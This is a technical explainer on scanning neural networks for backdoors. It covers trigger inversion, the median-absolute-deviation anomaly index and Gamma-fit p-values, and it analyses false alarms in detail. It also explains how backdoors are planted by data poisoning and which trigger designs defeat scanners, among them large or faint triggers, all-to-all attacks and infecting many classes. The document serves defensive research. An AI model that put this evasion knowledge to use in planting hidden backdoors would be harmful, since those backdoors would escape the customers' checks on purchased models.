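# Telling real backdoors from false alarms in neural-network trojan scanning: trigger quality scores and anomaly tests

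## How a scanner recovers a candidate trigger

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has hidden in a neural network. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and the network works normally on all other inputs. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In these networks, the trigger is often a small patch. The network assigns an image with the patch to the target class, which the attacker chose, instead of the image's true class, called the victim class.

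In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a network to recognize 43 German road signs and planted a backdoor in it. The trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner of a 32-by-32 image. When the square was added to test images, the network classified 97.4% of them as one chosen sign, whatever sign they showed.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the method for planting the backdoor. An attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains the network on the altered set. The stamped images show different traffic signs and share only the trigger and the label, so the network learns to treat the trigger as strong enough evidence for the target class to override the rest of the image.

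A customer who tests a purchased model on held-out images will not notice the backdoor and will accept the model. The infected sign classifier got 96.5% of clean images right, compared with 96.8% for the same network trained on unaltered data. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues planted 90 backdoors, one per network, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

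Trojan scanners are meant for that customer, who has the trained network and a few clean, correctly labelled inputs. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes fewer than 20 per class. The customer does not have an example of the trigger or the training data, where the stamped images might reveal the attack. They also do not know which class the trigger targets, or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

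Trigger inversion uses optimisation to look for a pattern that makes a model assign many clean inputs to a chosen class. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, ran detection contests on thousands of models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in those contests.

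### Stamping and searching

The search needs a formula for "put a patch on this image" that gradient-based optimisation can work with. Wang and colleagues use two arrays, a mask m and a pattern δ. The pattern holds colours. The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the image there. The stamped image x′ is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Take a pixel of brightness 100 and a pattern value of 255. If the mask is 0 the pixel stays at 100, and if the mask is 1 it becomes 255. At 0.2 it becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. Real attacks of the patch kind use only 0 and 1. The values in between are there for the search, because they let it grow or shrink the patch in small steps and follow the gradient.

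The search then looks for the m and δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

over the available clean images x. Here f is the network and t is the class under test. The loss is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives class t a high probability. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values, and it serves as the size of the trigger. The planted square has an L1 norm of 16, and a mask that covered the whole 32-by-32 image would have 1,024. The weight λ sets how much a large trigger costs relative to a failed misclassification.

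To find a trigger for class t, the scanner stamps an initial mask m and pattern δ on a batch of clean images from other classes and feeds the results to the network. It computes the objective and its gradient with respect to m and δ, then changes both slightly to reduce the objective, keeping the network's weights fixed. It repeats this with the next batch, adjusting λ so that the trigger shrinks as far as it can while still sending more than 99% of the images to class t. Shen and colleagues organise the same search into rounds. A round succeeds when the scanner finds a trigger that works on at least 99% of the images and has a smaller mask than the last one, and fails if ten passes over the data produce no such trigger. The mask and pattern at the end of the search are the candidate trigger for class t.

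When t is the attacker's target class, the candidate can closely match the original trigger. For the sign classifier, Wang and colleagues recovered a patch with an L1 norm of 14.71 in the same corner as the original white square. Some of its pixels were not white because the network had not learned the square's exact colour, and others were missing because the size penalty had removed pixels the backdoor did not need. The match is much looser for some attacks. In two face-recognition models whose attacker had designed the trigger around particular neurons, the recovered patches set off the same backdoor but were far smaller than the planted ones and appeared in a different part of the image.

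The target class is unknown, so the scanner repeats the run for every class. The sign classifier takes 43 runs and yields 43 candidates. Wang and colleagues needed about 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all, to scan a face-recognition network that identifies 1,283 people.

### Why every class of every model yields a pattern

The same loop on a clean model also returns 43 patterns. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the objective being non-convex. It has many local optima, where no small change to the pattern improves it, and the search settles in one of them even if a better one exists elsewhere. The paper argues that the search will always find a local optimum, for any class and any deep network.

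A pattern can work as a trigger because it shows the target class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) points out that if you replace 80% of an image with a picture of another class, the model will very probably, and correctly, predict that other class. In the extreme case, the mask is 1 everywhere and the pattern is a photograph of a stop sign. Every stamped image then becomes that photograph, and the network classifies it as a stop sign. A trigger with a perfect success rate therefore exists for every class the network can recognise, so finding one is not by itself evidence of a backdoor. The useful evidence is how small the search can make the trigger.

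Unfortunately, the search can often shrink a candidate trigger a long way in clean models too. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a printed sticker that causes standard, untampered image classifiers to label photographs of other things "toaster". One network classified a photo of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence, and as a toaster with 99% once the sticker lay beside it. The sticker also worked much better than a picture of a real toaster, so it was doing more than showing the network an object of the target class. They made it by maximising the average log-probability of the target class over many images, which is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy in the inversion objective. Their objective has no penalty on size, and they shifted, scaled and rotated the patch at random in each image, whereas trigger inversion keeps the pattern in one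 place. Apart from these differences, attacking a clean model this way and scanning for a backdoor are nearly the same computation.

A single network may have many such patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for faint disturbances that change a network's answer when added to almost any photograph. By shuffling the images used in the search, they found five disturbances that had almost nothing in common pixel by pixel, all for the same clean network. So the order of the data alone can lead a search to very different results. This is weaker evidence about patches aimed at a chosen class, because these disturbances cover the whole image and push it towards any wrong class.

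Results like these blur the clear distinction that early work on backdoors drew between triggers and ordinary adversarial examples. An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered to fool a network, and the alteration fits that one input. Wang and colleagues contrast it with a trigger, which works on arbitrary inputs and which somebody must first train into the model. The contrast holds for alterations made for a single image, and trigger inversion optimises over many images at once because a pattern that fools the network on only one will not reach a 99% success rate. It does not hold for the toaster sticker, which is universal and needed no tampering with the model. Reese and colleagues accept that triggers and universal adversarial patterns behave very similarly, and that a strong response to a patch could indicate either. An attacker trains a trigger into the model but finds an adversarial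 pattern after training, and the scanner has no access to that history. The TrojAI organisers tried to widen the gap by training the contest models to resist adversarial examples, but false positives remained a major issue throughout the programme.

### What a candidate can be

Guo and colleagues sort the possibilities into three:

- the planted trigger, or something close enough to it to set off the same backdoor;
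- an incorrect trigger, which comes from an infected model but has nothing to do with what the attacker did. It may belong to a class the attacker never targeted, or to the target class while hardly overlapping the planted patch;
- a pattern from a clean model, which becomes a false alarm if the scanner reports it.

Incorrect triggers and patterns from clean models arise in the same way, and both can be natural backdoors, which are patterns that act like triggers although nobody planted them. They are worth distinguishing because they lead to different mistakes. A scanner can flag a class as a backdoor's target or a model as infected, and it usually flags a model if it flags at least one of the model's classes.

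*Neural Cleanse* reports scans of six infected models and their clean counterparts. The scanner classified every model correctly but wrongly flagged 24 classes. In the infected face-recognition network with 1,283 people, it flagged the target class and 23 others, just under 2% of the uninfected classes. The remaining error was in another infected model. Wang and colleagues did not think this was a problem in practice, because the wrongly flagged classes were easier to attack than the rest and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. That is reasonable when the model is infected anyway, but in a clean model a single wrongly flagged class is enough to get the whole model labeled infected. A low count of model-level errors among infected models is therefore weak evidence of how the scanner will treat clean ones.

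The model-level count can also make a scanner look better than it is. If the scanner flags an infected model because of an incorrect trigger and misses the planted one, its verdict is right by luck. Anyone who then uses the recovered pattern to repair the model may be working on the wrong class.

### Backdoors with a single victim class

The white square makes the network classify any sign as the target sign, so it is a universal backdoor. An attacker can also plant a class-specific backdoor, where the trigger works only on one victim class. Gu and colleagues built one for American road signs. Each of the three Post-it-sized stickers they tried made the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, with a success rate above 90%. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers of the TrojAI contests limited the trigger to the victim class by also putting it on training images from other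 classes and leaving those labels correct. The network therefore had to learn the combination of trigger and victim class.

Searching once per target class works poorly for such a backdoor. If the sign classifier had one with a single victim class, and the clean images came equally from the 42 classes other than the target, the planted trigger would flip only about 2% of them. A trigger must flip 99% to pass the search, so the search rejects the planted one and returns something larger. The remedy is to run a separate search for each pair of victim and target, using only images of the victim class. This raises the number of searches for N classes from N to N(N − 1), which is 1,806 for the road signs and 999,000 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

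In practice, the search takes too long without shortcuts. Shen and colleagues report that *Neural Cleanse* could not finish scanning a contest model with 23 classes in 15 hours, when the contest allowed about ten minutes. Their own scanner runs every search for two short rounds, then mostly continues those whose triggers are already small or shrinking fastest. It occasionally picks a search at random in case the right pair started slowly. With a quick filter to discard unpromising pairs first, the scanner took under six minutes per model on average in that round of the contest.

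More searches do not help if the stamping formula cannot describe the trigger. The formula blends the image with one fixed pattern. Some TrojAI triggers were Instagram-style photo filters, which recolour each pixel based on its original colour, and no single mask and pattern can reproduce that. A clean result from a patch search is therefore evidence only about patch triggers. *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of how to adapt scanners to known attacks, points out more generally that an inversion method that works against one attack may fail against another.

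### Scoring a candidate and judging the score

The search always returns a candidate, so a scanner's designer must decide separately how to score candidates and which scores count as abnormal. Wang and colleagues score each candidate by its size, measured as the L1 norm, and compare it with the others from the same model using an anomaly index, which measures how far a score lies from the median. Guo and colleagues keep that comparison but replace the score, because they found that size alone separates planted triggers from the rest very poorly. Shen and colleagues still use size but replace the comparison with a fixed limit. They classify a model as infected if its smallest trigger is below 300 for the TrojAI models or 350 for ImageNet. A fixed limit still works for a model with five classes, where there are few other candidates to compare with, but someone has to choose it. To see how much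 the choice mattered, Shen and colleagues tried five values on 40 models whose status they already knew. A customer with one suspicious model cannot run that test.

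## Trigger size and the median absolute deviation test

A scanner can set a limit without using other models by comparing the candidate triggers from one model with each other. Wang and colleagues used this approach in *Neural Cleanse*, and they compared candidates by size because they thought of a trigger as a shortcut. A classifier divides the space of possible images into a region for each class. Moving images from all the other regions into the region of class t normally takes a large change, but in an infected model the attacker's patch is enough.

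Let s(t) be the smallest mask norm that turns images of every other class into class t, and let |T| be the norm of the planted trigger. The argument has four premises:

- The planted trigger already sends any image to the target class t, so the smallest sufficient change cannot be larger than the trigger: s(t) ≤ |T|.
- Attackers want to avoid notice, so |T| is small.
- Nobody built a shortcut to the other classes, so s(i) is much larger than |T| for every uninfected class i.
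- Attackers infect only a few classes, so most of the norms in a model show what is normal for that model.

If all four hold, only the target class has an unusually small candidate. The bound s(t) ≤ |T| follows from the definition of a universal backdoor, while the rest are assumptions about attackers and networks. The scanner cannot measure s(t) directly and has only the norm of the candidate that the search returned, so the argument works only if the search gets close to the minimum for the target class.

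### The anomaly index

To decide what counts as unusually small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). Suppose a network has seven classes whose candidates have norms of 16, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The median is 65. The distances from it are 49, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 10. If L(t) is the norm for class t and M is the median of all the norms, the anomaly index is

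index(t) = |L(t) − M| / (1.4826 · MAD)

which for the smallest norm gives 49 / 14.83, or 3.3.

The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The index therefore measures distance from the median in estimated standard deviations. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2, which they equate with a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. They flag only classes with norms below the median, because an unusually large norm means the class is hard to reach.

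The more familiar way to find outliers uses the mean and the standard deviation. Leys, Ley and Klein (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, advise against the common rule of three standard deviations around the mean and recommend the median and the MAD. Among the seven norms, the small value of 16 itself lowers the mean to 60.1 and raises the standard deviation to 19.7, so it is only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean and the rule misses it. The MAD would still be 10 if the smallest norm were 1 instead of 16. In a network with ten classes, no norm can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, however small it is. Some recent scanners still use the mean. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which scans versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, standardises its class scores with the mean and standard deviation and flags a model if the highest result is at least 2.

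Wang and colleagues released their code with an infected traffic-sign model as an example. The 43 candidates have a median norm of 64.47 and a scaled MAD (the MAD times 1.4826) of 13.24. The smallest candidate, for class 33, has a norm of 16.12. Its index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

and it is the only class that the test flags. The cut-off in this model is 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38, so a candidate a little more than twice as large would still have led to a flag.

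### An upper limit on the index

A norm cannot be negative, so the index of a small trigger cannot exceed the median divided by the scaled MAD. In the traffic-sign model, that limit is 64.47 / 13.24 = 4.87, which a trigger would reach only if it changed nothing. The planted trigger scores 3.65.

The limit varies between models because it depends on how widely the norms are spread. If the scaled MAD is more than half the median (an unscaled MAD above about 34% of the median), the limit is below 2 and the test cannot flag any class. With the same median of 64.47 and a scaled MAD of 33, even a one-pixel trigger would score less than 1.95. A low index can therefore mean either that no candidate is small or that the candidates vary too much in size for the test to work, so a user should check the limit before treating a low index as a sign that the model is clean.

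*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a scanner for attacks with several target classes, avoids the limit by taking the reciprocal of each size first. Small triggers then become large numbers, which have no such ceiling. In the traffic-sign model, the reciprocals of the smallest norm and the median are 0.062 and 0.0155. If the other norms are fairly close to the median, the index is roughly 15 instead of 3.65. But the reciprocal raises the score of a naturally small trigger in a clean model just as much, so it doesn't make real backdoors easier to tell from false alarms.

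### Results on six infected models

Wang and colleagues tested four models they had infected by altering the training data: the digit and road-sign classifiers and two face-recognition networks, YouTube Face with 1,283 people and PubFig with 65. They also tested two infected face-recognition models from another group, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, which identify 2,622 people. All six infected models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In each infected model, the target class had the smallest norm. The separation held when they repeated the scans with half of the test images instead of the training images.

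This is good evidence that the score responds to planted patches, but weak evidence about false alarms. The two Trojan models started from the same clean network, so the six clean counterparts are only five distinct networks. A scanner that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still make no errors on five of them about one time in twenty.

The class-level results were worse, with 23 wrong flags in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. The test was meant to detect planted triggers, so defending these flags on the grounds that the classes really are easier to attack changes what a flag means.

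The number of flagged classes also fits poorly with the 95% figure. If norms followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 classes would fall more than two standard deviations below the median by chance. The infected YouTube Face model had 24 flagged classes, including the real target, but its clean counterpart had none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that norms are non-negative and asymmetric, and cite later work showing that the MAD also suits asymmetric distributions. The MAD does measure the spread of such distributions, but equating an index of 2 with a probability of 95% assumes a normal distribution.

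### The low-cost version

Wang and colleagues estimate that a full scan of a Trojan model can take up to 17 days. Their faster version relies on the search finding a rough trigger within a few iterations and spending the rest refining it. The scanner runs the searches for all classes side by side and ranks the classes by norm after each iteration. It stops when more than 50 of the 100 classes with the smallest norms have stayed the same from one iteration to the next for ten iterations. It then completes the search for the current top 100 and for another 100 classes chosen at random. The random classes are needed to estimate the median and the MAD, because the top 100 were chosen for their small norms and would make a small trigger look ordinary.

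On YouTube Face this took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2, with 35 minutes for the short searches and 44 for the full ones. The anomaly index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full scan, so the verdict on the model did not change. The scanner again flagged the target class, but it wrongly flagged 9 other classes instead of 23. Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop. Classes with unusually small norms should mostly be in the top 100, so the drop probably came from a slightly different estimate of the spread or from searches that ended in different places.

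### A high index does not mean a faithful trigger

The table compares the planted triggers with the candidates recovered for the target classes. Wang and colleagues calculated the neuron overlap by taking the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, then dividing the number in both sets by the number in either set.

| Infected model | Planted norm | Recovered norm | Neuron overlap |
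| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.00 | 0.81 |
| German road signs | 16 | 14.71 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.12 |

All the recovered triggers have a success rate above 97.5%, but the one for Trojan Square is less than a tenth the size of the planted trigger and relies largely on different neurons. The bound s(t) ≤ |T| allows the smaller size because it sets only a maximum. The more of the planted pattern the search can discard, the smaller the norm and the higher the anomaly index.

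The difference matters when someone uses the recovered trigger to repair the model. Wang and colleagues tried switching off the neurons that the recovered trigger activates. In Trojan Square, removing 30% of the neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A user who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought the backdoor was mostly gone. Retraining the model on correctly labelled images stamped with the recovered trigger worked much better, cutting the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.7%. However, retraining on clean images alone cut it to 10.9%, so most of that improvement did not depend on having found a trigger.

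### When the premises fail

**The search does not get close to the minimum.** In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) ran the published code on four large architectures with 19 to 152 layers. They trained each on the road signs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with a backdoor and once without. The triggers covered only 3.5% of the image and worked more than 99% of the time, so the method should have caught them. It flagged only the infected model in one of the eight pairs, both models in two, and neither in five. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct, but with one pair per setting they cannot rule out other causes. Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion often needs careful tuning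 to converge to meaningful patterns.

**The trigger is large.** Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square on the road signs. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, its norm was similar to those of the uninfected classes and the index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for the digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, since uninfected classes need larger triggers when there are more classes to override. An attacker can also cover the whole image with a faint pattern. At 20% strength over a 32-by-32 image, the pattern has a norm of 205, more than three times the median in the traffic-sign example, although a person might barely notice it. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) treats a large, diffuse mask as a sign that the real trigger covers the whole input, for instance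 by warping it, and that a mask cannot capture it. Under the size test, the same mask would suggest an uninfected class.

**When the trigger works on only some classes**, the bound s(t) ≤ |T| no longer applies to a search over all classes. For searches over pairs of classes, Wang and colleagues apply the same outlier test to the norms of the pairs, which worked on the only digit classifier they tried. In *UMD*, Xiang and colleagues applied a MAD test to all pairs in each of ten clean CIFAR-10 models, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, and it flagged all ten. Their triggers were faint changes to the whole image instead of patches, but the problem is general because, among many pairs, some are easy to confuse even in a clean model.

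The MAD tolerates a few outliers, but the test starts to fail well before half the classes are infected. Wang and colleagues gave each infected class its own trigger and could detect the infection when up to 3 of 10 digits, 24 of the 65 people in PubFig or 375 of the 1,283 in YouTube Face were infected. For road signs, detection became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected.

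Each additional small norm lowers the median and, because it lies far from the median, raises the MAD, so the anomaly index of every infected class falls. Suppose the uninfected norms in the traffic-sign example follow a normal distribution around 64.47 with a standard deviation of 13.24, and every infected class has a norm of 16.12. With eight infected classes, the median drops to about 61, the scaled MAD rises to about 18, and the index of each infected class is 2.5 instead of 3.65. With thirteen, the index is 1.7 and the test flags none of them. In the real experiment, the searches still recovered every planted trigger, and all the infected classes had smaller norms than the uninfected ones, so a person looking at the candidates could have spotted the attack even though the index did not flag it.

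If every class is a target, the test has no uninfected class for comparison. The candidate triggers may all be small, but the median is then small too, so none stands out. An attacker can do this with an all-to-all attack, in which a single trigger turns each class into a different one. Xiang and colleagues found that *Neural Cleanse* caught 30% of such models on CIFAR-10, where it also flagged 40% of the clean ones. It caught 35% on the road signs and 15% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. These attacks also break a second premise, because each target class has only one victim class. Some of the models also had a faint trigger spread across the image, which is not the kind *Neural Cleanse* is designed to find.

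Putting several triggers on one target class, by contrast, does not hide that class, because any one of them is enough to keep s(t) small. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions. A single scan found only one of them, and it took three rounds of scanning and repair to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

**The test is unreliable when a model has few classes.** With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two norms. Both norms are equally far from it, that distance is also the MAD, and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. As Qiu and colleagues point out, the test therefore passes every two-class model, infected or clean. With three classes, the index can be large by chance. Norms of 50, 60 and 61 give a MAD of 1 and an index of 6.7 for the smallest, only because the other two happen to be close together. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in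 *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, therefore don't compare classes. They find the smallest change that makes the network misclassify one image, then measure how often the same change works on other images of that class. They count a class as a target if the average rate is above one half, however many classes the model has.

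## Significance tests and the expected rate of false alarms

Wang and colleagues equate an anomaly index above 2 with a 95% probability of being an outlier. This means only that, if norms were normally distributed, about 95% of uninfected classes would have an index below 2. The chance that a flagged model is infected also depends on how common backdoors are. Qiu and colleagues misread the threshold when they wrote that any model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, and *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) interprets the index in the same way.

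Suppose a company scans 1,000 ten-class models, 10 of them infected. The scanner catches all 10 and also flags 21% of the clean models, the rate a threshold of 2 would give if norms were independent and normal. The scan then produces about 200 false alarms, so fewer than one in twenty of the flagged models has a backdoor.

### One threshold for many classes

The rate is 21% because the scanner tests ten classes at once. It flags only small norms, so only the lower half of the 5% matters, and an uninfected class has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the centre. If a clean model has K independent, normal norms, the chance that at least one falls that low is

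1 − (1 − 0.023)^K

A scanner can compensate by raising the threshold as the number of classes grows. In *UMD*, Xiang and colleagues use the threshold

θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

where β is the false alarm rate the user will accept, N is the number of values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The table applies both formulas, with β set to 5%.

| Classes | Expected flags in a clean model | Clean models flagged at 2 | Threshold for 5% |
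| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.23 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 0.98 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 1,283 | 29 | nearly all | 3.94 |

These figures assume the median and the MAD are known exactly. With only ten norms, both are rough estimates, so extreme indices are more common and the rate is above 21%.

Some experiments come close to the calculated rates. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that a threshold of 2 flagged 6 of 10 clean models trained on the 43 road signs. Ten models are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2020), Xiang, Miller and Kesidis ran four versions of *Neural Cleanse* on 25 clean CIFAR-10 models. The versions flagged between one and seven models, where the calculation predicts about five.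 *UMD*, by Xiang and colleagues, used a different network architecture and found that *Neural Cleanse* flagged only 10% of clean road-sign models.

The face-recognition network with 1,283 people is a stronger test of the normal assumption. The scanner wrongly flagged 23 classes in the infected model, close to the expected 29, but none in the clean counterpart. If the norms were independent and normally distributed, the probability of no flags would be about one in seven trillion. Dependence between classes does not explain this well, because the scanner measures each norm against the median and spread of the same 1,283 norms. Even if a common factor had shifted them all, about 2.3% of a bell-shaped set would still fall below the cut-off. The clean norms must have had a shorter lower tail than a normal distribution, and the infected model's tail was evidently different, so the agreement between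 23 and 29 does not support the normal assumption.

The higher threshold relies on the same assumption. The real backdoor in the infected face model has an index of 3.91, so the corrected threshold of 3.94 would have missed it. Yet the clean version of that model caused no false alarm even at a threshold of 2.

### Fitting a null distribution to the model

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis estimate the null distribution from the model under test. They argue that in a model with K classes, *Neural Cleanse* has at most K − 1 uninfected classes to compare a suspect with, which may be too few to judge it reliably. Their scanner, which later papers call PT-RED, looks for faint changes that an attacker adds to the whole image or to a few pixels. It searches separately for every pair of victim and target class, so a ten-class model gives 90 values instead of ten.

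For each pair, the search starts from a blank perturbation and takes small gradient steps until the model classifies at least 80% of the victim-class images as the target class. The search has no penalty on size, but the perturbation stays small because the search starts from zero and stops as soon as enough images have changed class. The scanner then measures the perturbation's size d, by default as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

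As in *UMD*, the score is the reciprocal of the size, r = 1/d, which puts backdoor pairs far out in the right tail. The scanner describes the reciprocals of ordinary pairs with a Gamma distribution, whose density is

g(r) = r^(a−1) · e^(−r/b) / (Γ(a) · b^a)

The parameter a controls the curve's shape, b stretches it, and the denominator makes the total probability 1. A Gamma distribution covers only positive values and has a longer tail on the right, so it suits reciprocals better than a symmetric normal curve. Xiang and colleagues note that other distributions with one tail would also work.

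A backdoor's own values must not influence the estimate of what is normal. PT-RED assumes at most one target class, which can belong to at most K − 1 backdoor pairs, so it leaves out the K − 1 largest reciprocals. In a ten-class model, it leaves out nine values and fits the curve to the other 81. Leaving out only the largest would not be enough, even for an attack on a single victim class. Xiang and colleagues planted backdoors that made models classify cars as trucks, and found that the same pattern often caused other classes to be classified as trucks too, an effect they call collateral damage.

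However, leaving out the largest values creates a bias if the model is clean. A curve fitted to the 81 smaller values as if they were a complete sample would have too thin a tail and cause false alarms. Similarly, if you estimated how tall adults can be from a sample without its tallest tenth and ignored the omission, the next very tall person you met would look like an anomaly.

PT-RED avoids this by fitting a conditional distribution. Let r_min be the smallest of the nine omitted values, and let G(r) be the probability that an ordinary value is at most r. The scanner chooses a and b to make the 81 remaining values as probable as possible given that all of them lie below r_min, which means maximising the product of

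g(r) / G(r_min)

over those values. Dividing by G(r_min) accounts for the cut, so the absence of larger values no longer counts as evidence that they are rare. The a and b that come out of this fit also define the full curve, including the part above r_min.

Xiang and colleagues compared this conditional fit with a simple fit to all 90 values, using 25 infected models for each of three attacks. At a threshold of 0.05, the conditional fit detected 92%, 92% and 100% of the infected models, while the simple fit detected 48%, 44% and 52%. Neither raised a false alarm on 25 clean models. The simple fit missed more infected models because it included the backdoor's values, which stretched the fitted curve enough that they no longer stood out.

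### The order-statistic p-value

Given the curve, the scanner takes the largest reciprocal, r_max, and calculates how often a clean model would produce one at least as large. One ordinary value stays at or below r_max with probability G(r_max). If the values are independent, all n of them do so with probability G(r_max)^n. The order-statistic p-value is therefore

p = 1 − G(r_max)^n

and the scanner reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. For PT-RED, n is the number of class pairs, K(K − 1).

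A simpler version comes from Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*. Their scanner finds one perturbation per target class and gradually gives more weight to the victim classes on which it works best, so there are only K values. It fits the Gamma curve to all of them except the largest and calculates 1 − G(r_max)^K. Take a model with ten classes:

- If G(r_max) = 0.99, the p-value is 1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096 and there is no alarm. Only 1% of ordinary values are this large, but the largest of ten will be in nearly one clean model out of ten.
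- If G(r_max) = 0.999, the p-value is 1 − 0.999^10 = 0.010 and the scanner reports a backdoor.

With 90 class pairs, a G of 0.999 gives a p-value of 0.086, which is no longer enough for an alarm. The exponent serves the same purpose as the rising threshold in *UMD* but does not require a normal distribution.

If the null distribution is right, p-values from clean models are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.05 gives 5% false alarms. In PT-RED's first tests, a threshold of 0.2 should have flagged five of the 25 clean models, but it flagged between zero and two, depending on the version. Xiang and colleagues explain that few of the clean reciprocals lay far out in the tail, so the p-values came out too high, averaging 0.59 in the basic version.

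Later tests of PT-RED found many more false alarms. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) ran it on 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, with the same 100 images per class but a different network, and it flagged seven. *UMD* (Xiang and colleagues) set it to a 5% false alarm rate, and it flagged 80% of clean road-sign models. One likely reason is that the 43 road-sign classes form 1,806 pairs, so an alarm at the 5% level requires a G of about 0.99997. With fewer than 1,806 values, one cannot check the fitted curve that far into the tail, where a small error in its shape can change the verdict.

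Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, leave out values by class instead of by size, which avoids systematically removing the upper tail. Their scanner, which inspects a training set as well as the model, takes each class in turn as the possible target. It leaves out the K − 1 pairs with that target, fits the Gamma curve to all the others, and calculates a p-value for the largest omitted reciprocal. Ten classes give ten p-values, and the smallest is often low by chance, so the scanner applies a further order-statistic test to it. If the p-values are independent, the probability of a smallest value of 0.01 or lower without a backdoor is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.096, which is too high to justify an alarm.

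The p-value does not depend on where the scores come from. CSO-LLM, a scanner for language models, reuses it.

### Class pairs that the model confuses anyway

Even a well-fitted null distribution can lead to a false alarm if a clean model has one pair of classes that is unusually easy to confuse. Suppose a clean model already mistakes 10% of cats for dogs. The search for a cat-to-dog perturbation starts at a 10% success rate instead of zero, so a smaller change is enough to reach 80%.

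Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how large a perturbation would have produced the initial confusion. While the search runs, the scanner records the size of the perturbation and the share of images it misclassifies at each step. It fits a polynomial to these points, usually a cubic, and shifts them to the right by an amount d₀ so that the curve passes through zero misclassification at zero size. The corrected score is

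r = 1 / (d + d₀)

If the measured size is 1.0 and the fitted d₀ is 0.2, the corrected size is 1.2 and the score falls from 1.0 to 0.83. Pairs with no initial confusion keep their original score.

Without the correction, the same scanner raised no false alarms on the 25 clean models, even at a threshold of 0.2, so the published experiments do not show whether the correction prevents them. At a strict threshold of 0.01, the correction increased the detection rate for models with a four-pixel trigger from 84% to 96%.

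Xiang and colleagues also point out that two classes can be very similar even if the model rarely confuses them. The correction then adds nothing, and the perturbation needed for that pair may still be as small as the one needed for a real backdoor.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes a related test in which similar classes caused false alarms. These classifiers recognise objects from sets of points in space, and the trigger is a small cluster of extra points near the object. For each victim class, the scanner looks for the closest position where one added point changes the model's answer for most objects. When fitting the null distribution, the scanner leaves out every value that shares the top candidate's target class, to guard against collateral damage.

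With closeness alone as the score, four of nine clean models had p-values below 0.05, one of them as low as 0.000008. Xiang and colleagues then made the score also depend on how far the position lay from objects of the target class and whether searches on single objects led to a similar position. With this combined score, the same test flagged eight of the nine infected models, one more than before, and none of the nine clean ones. The p-value only measures how unusual a candidate is on the chosen score, so a natural backdoor with an extreme score will still cause an alarm.

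### MM-BD: a score that needs no images

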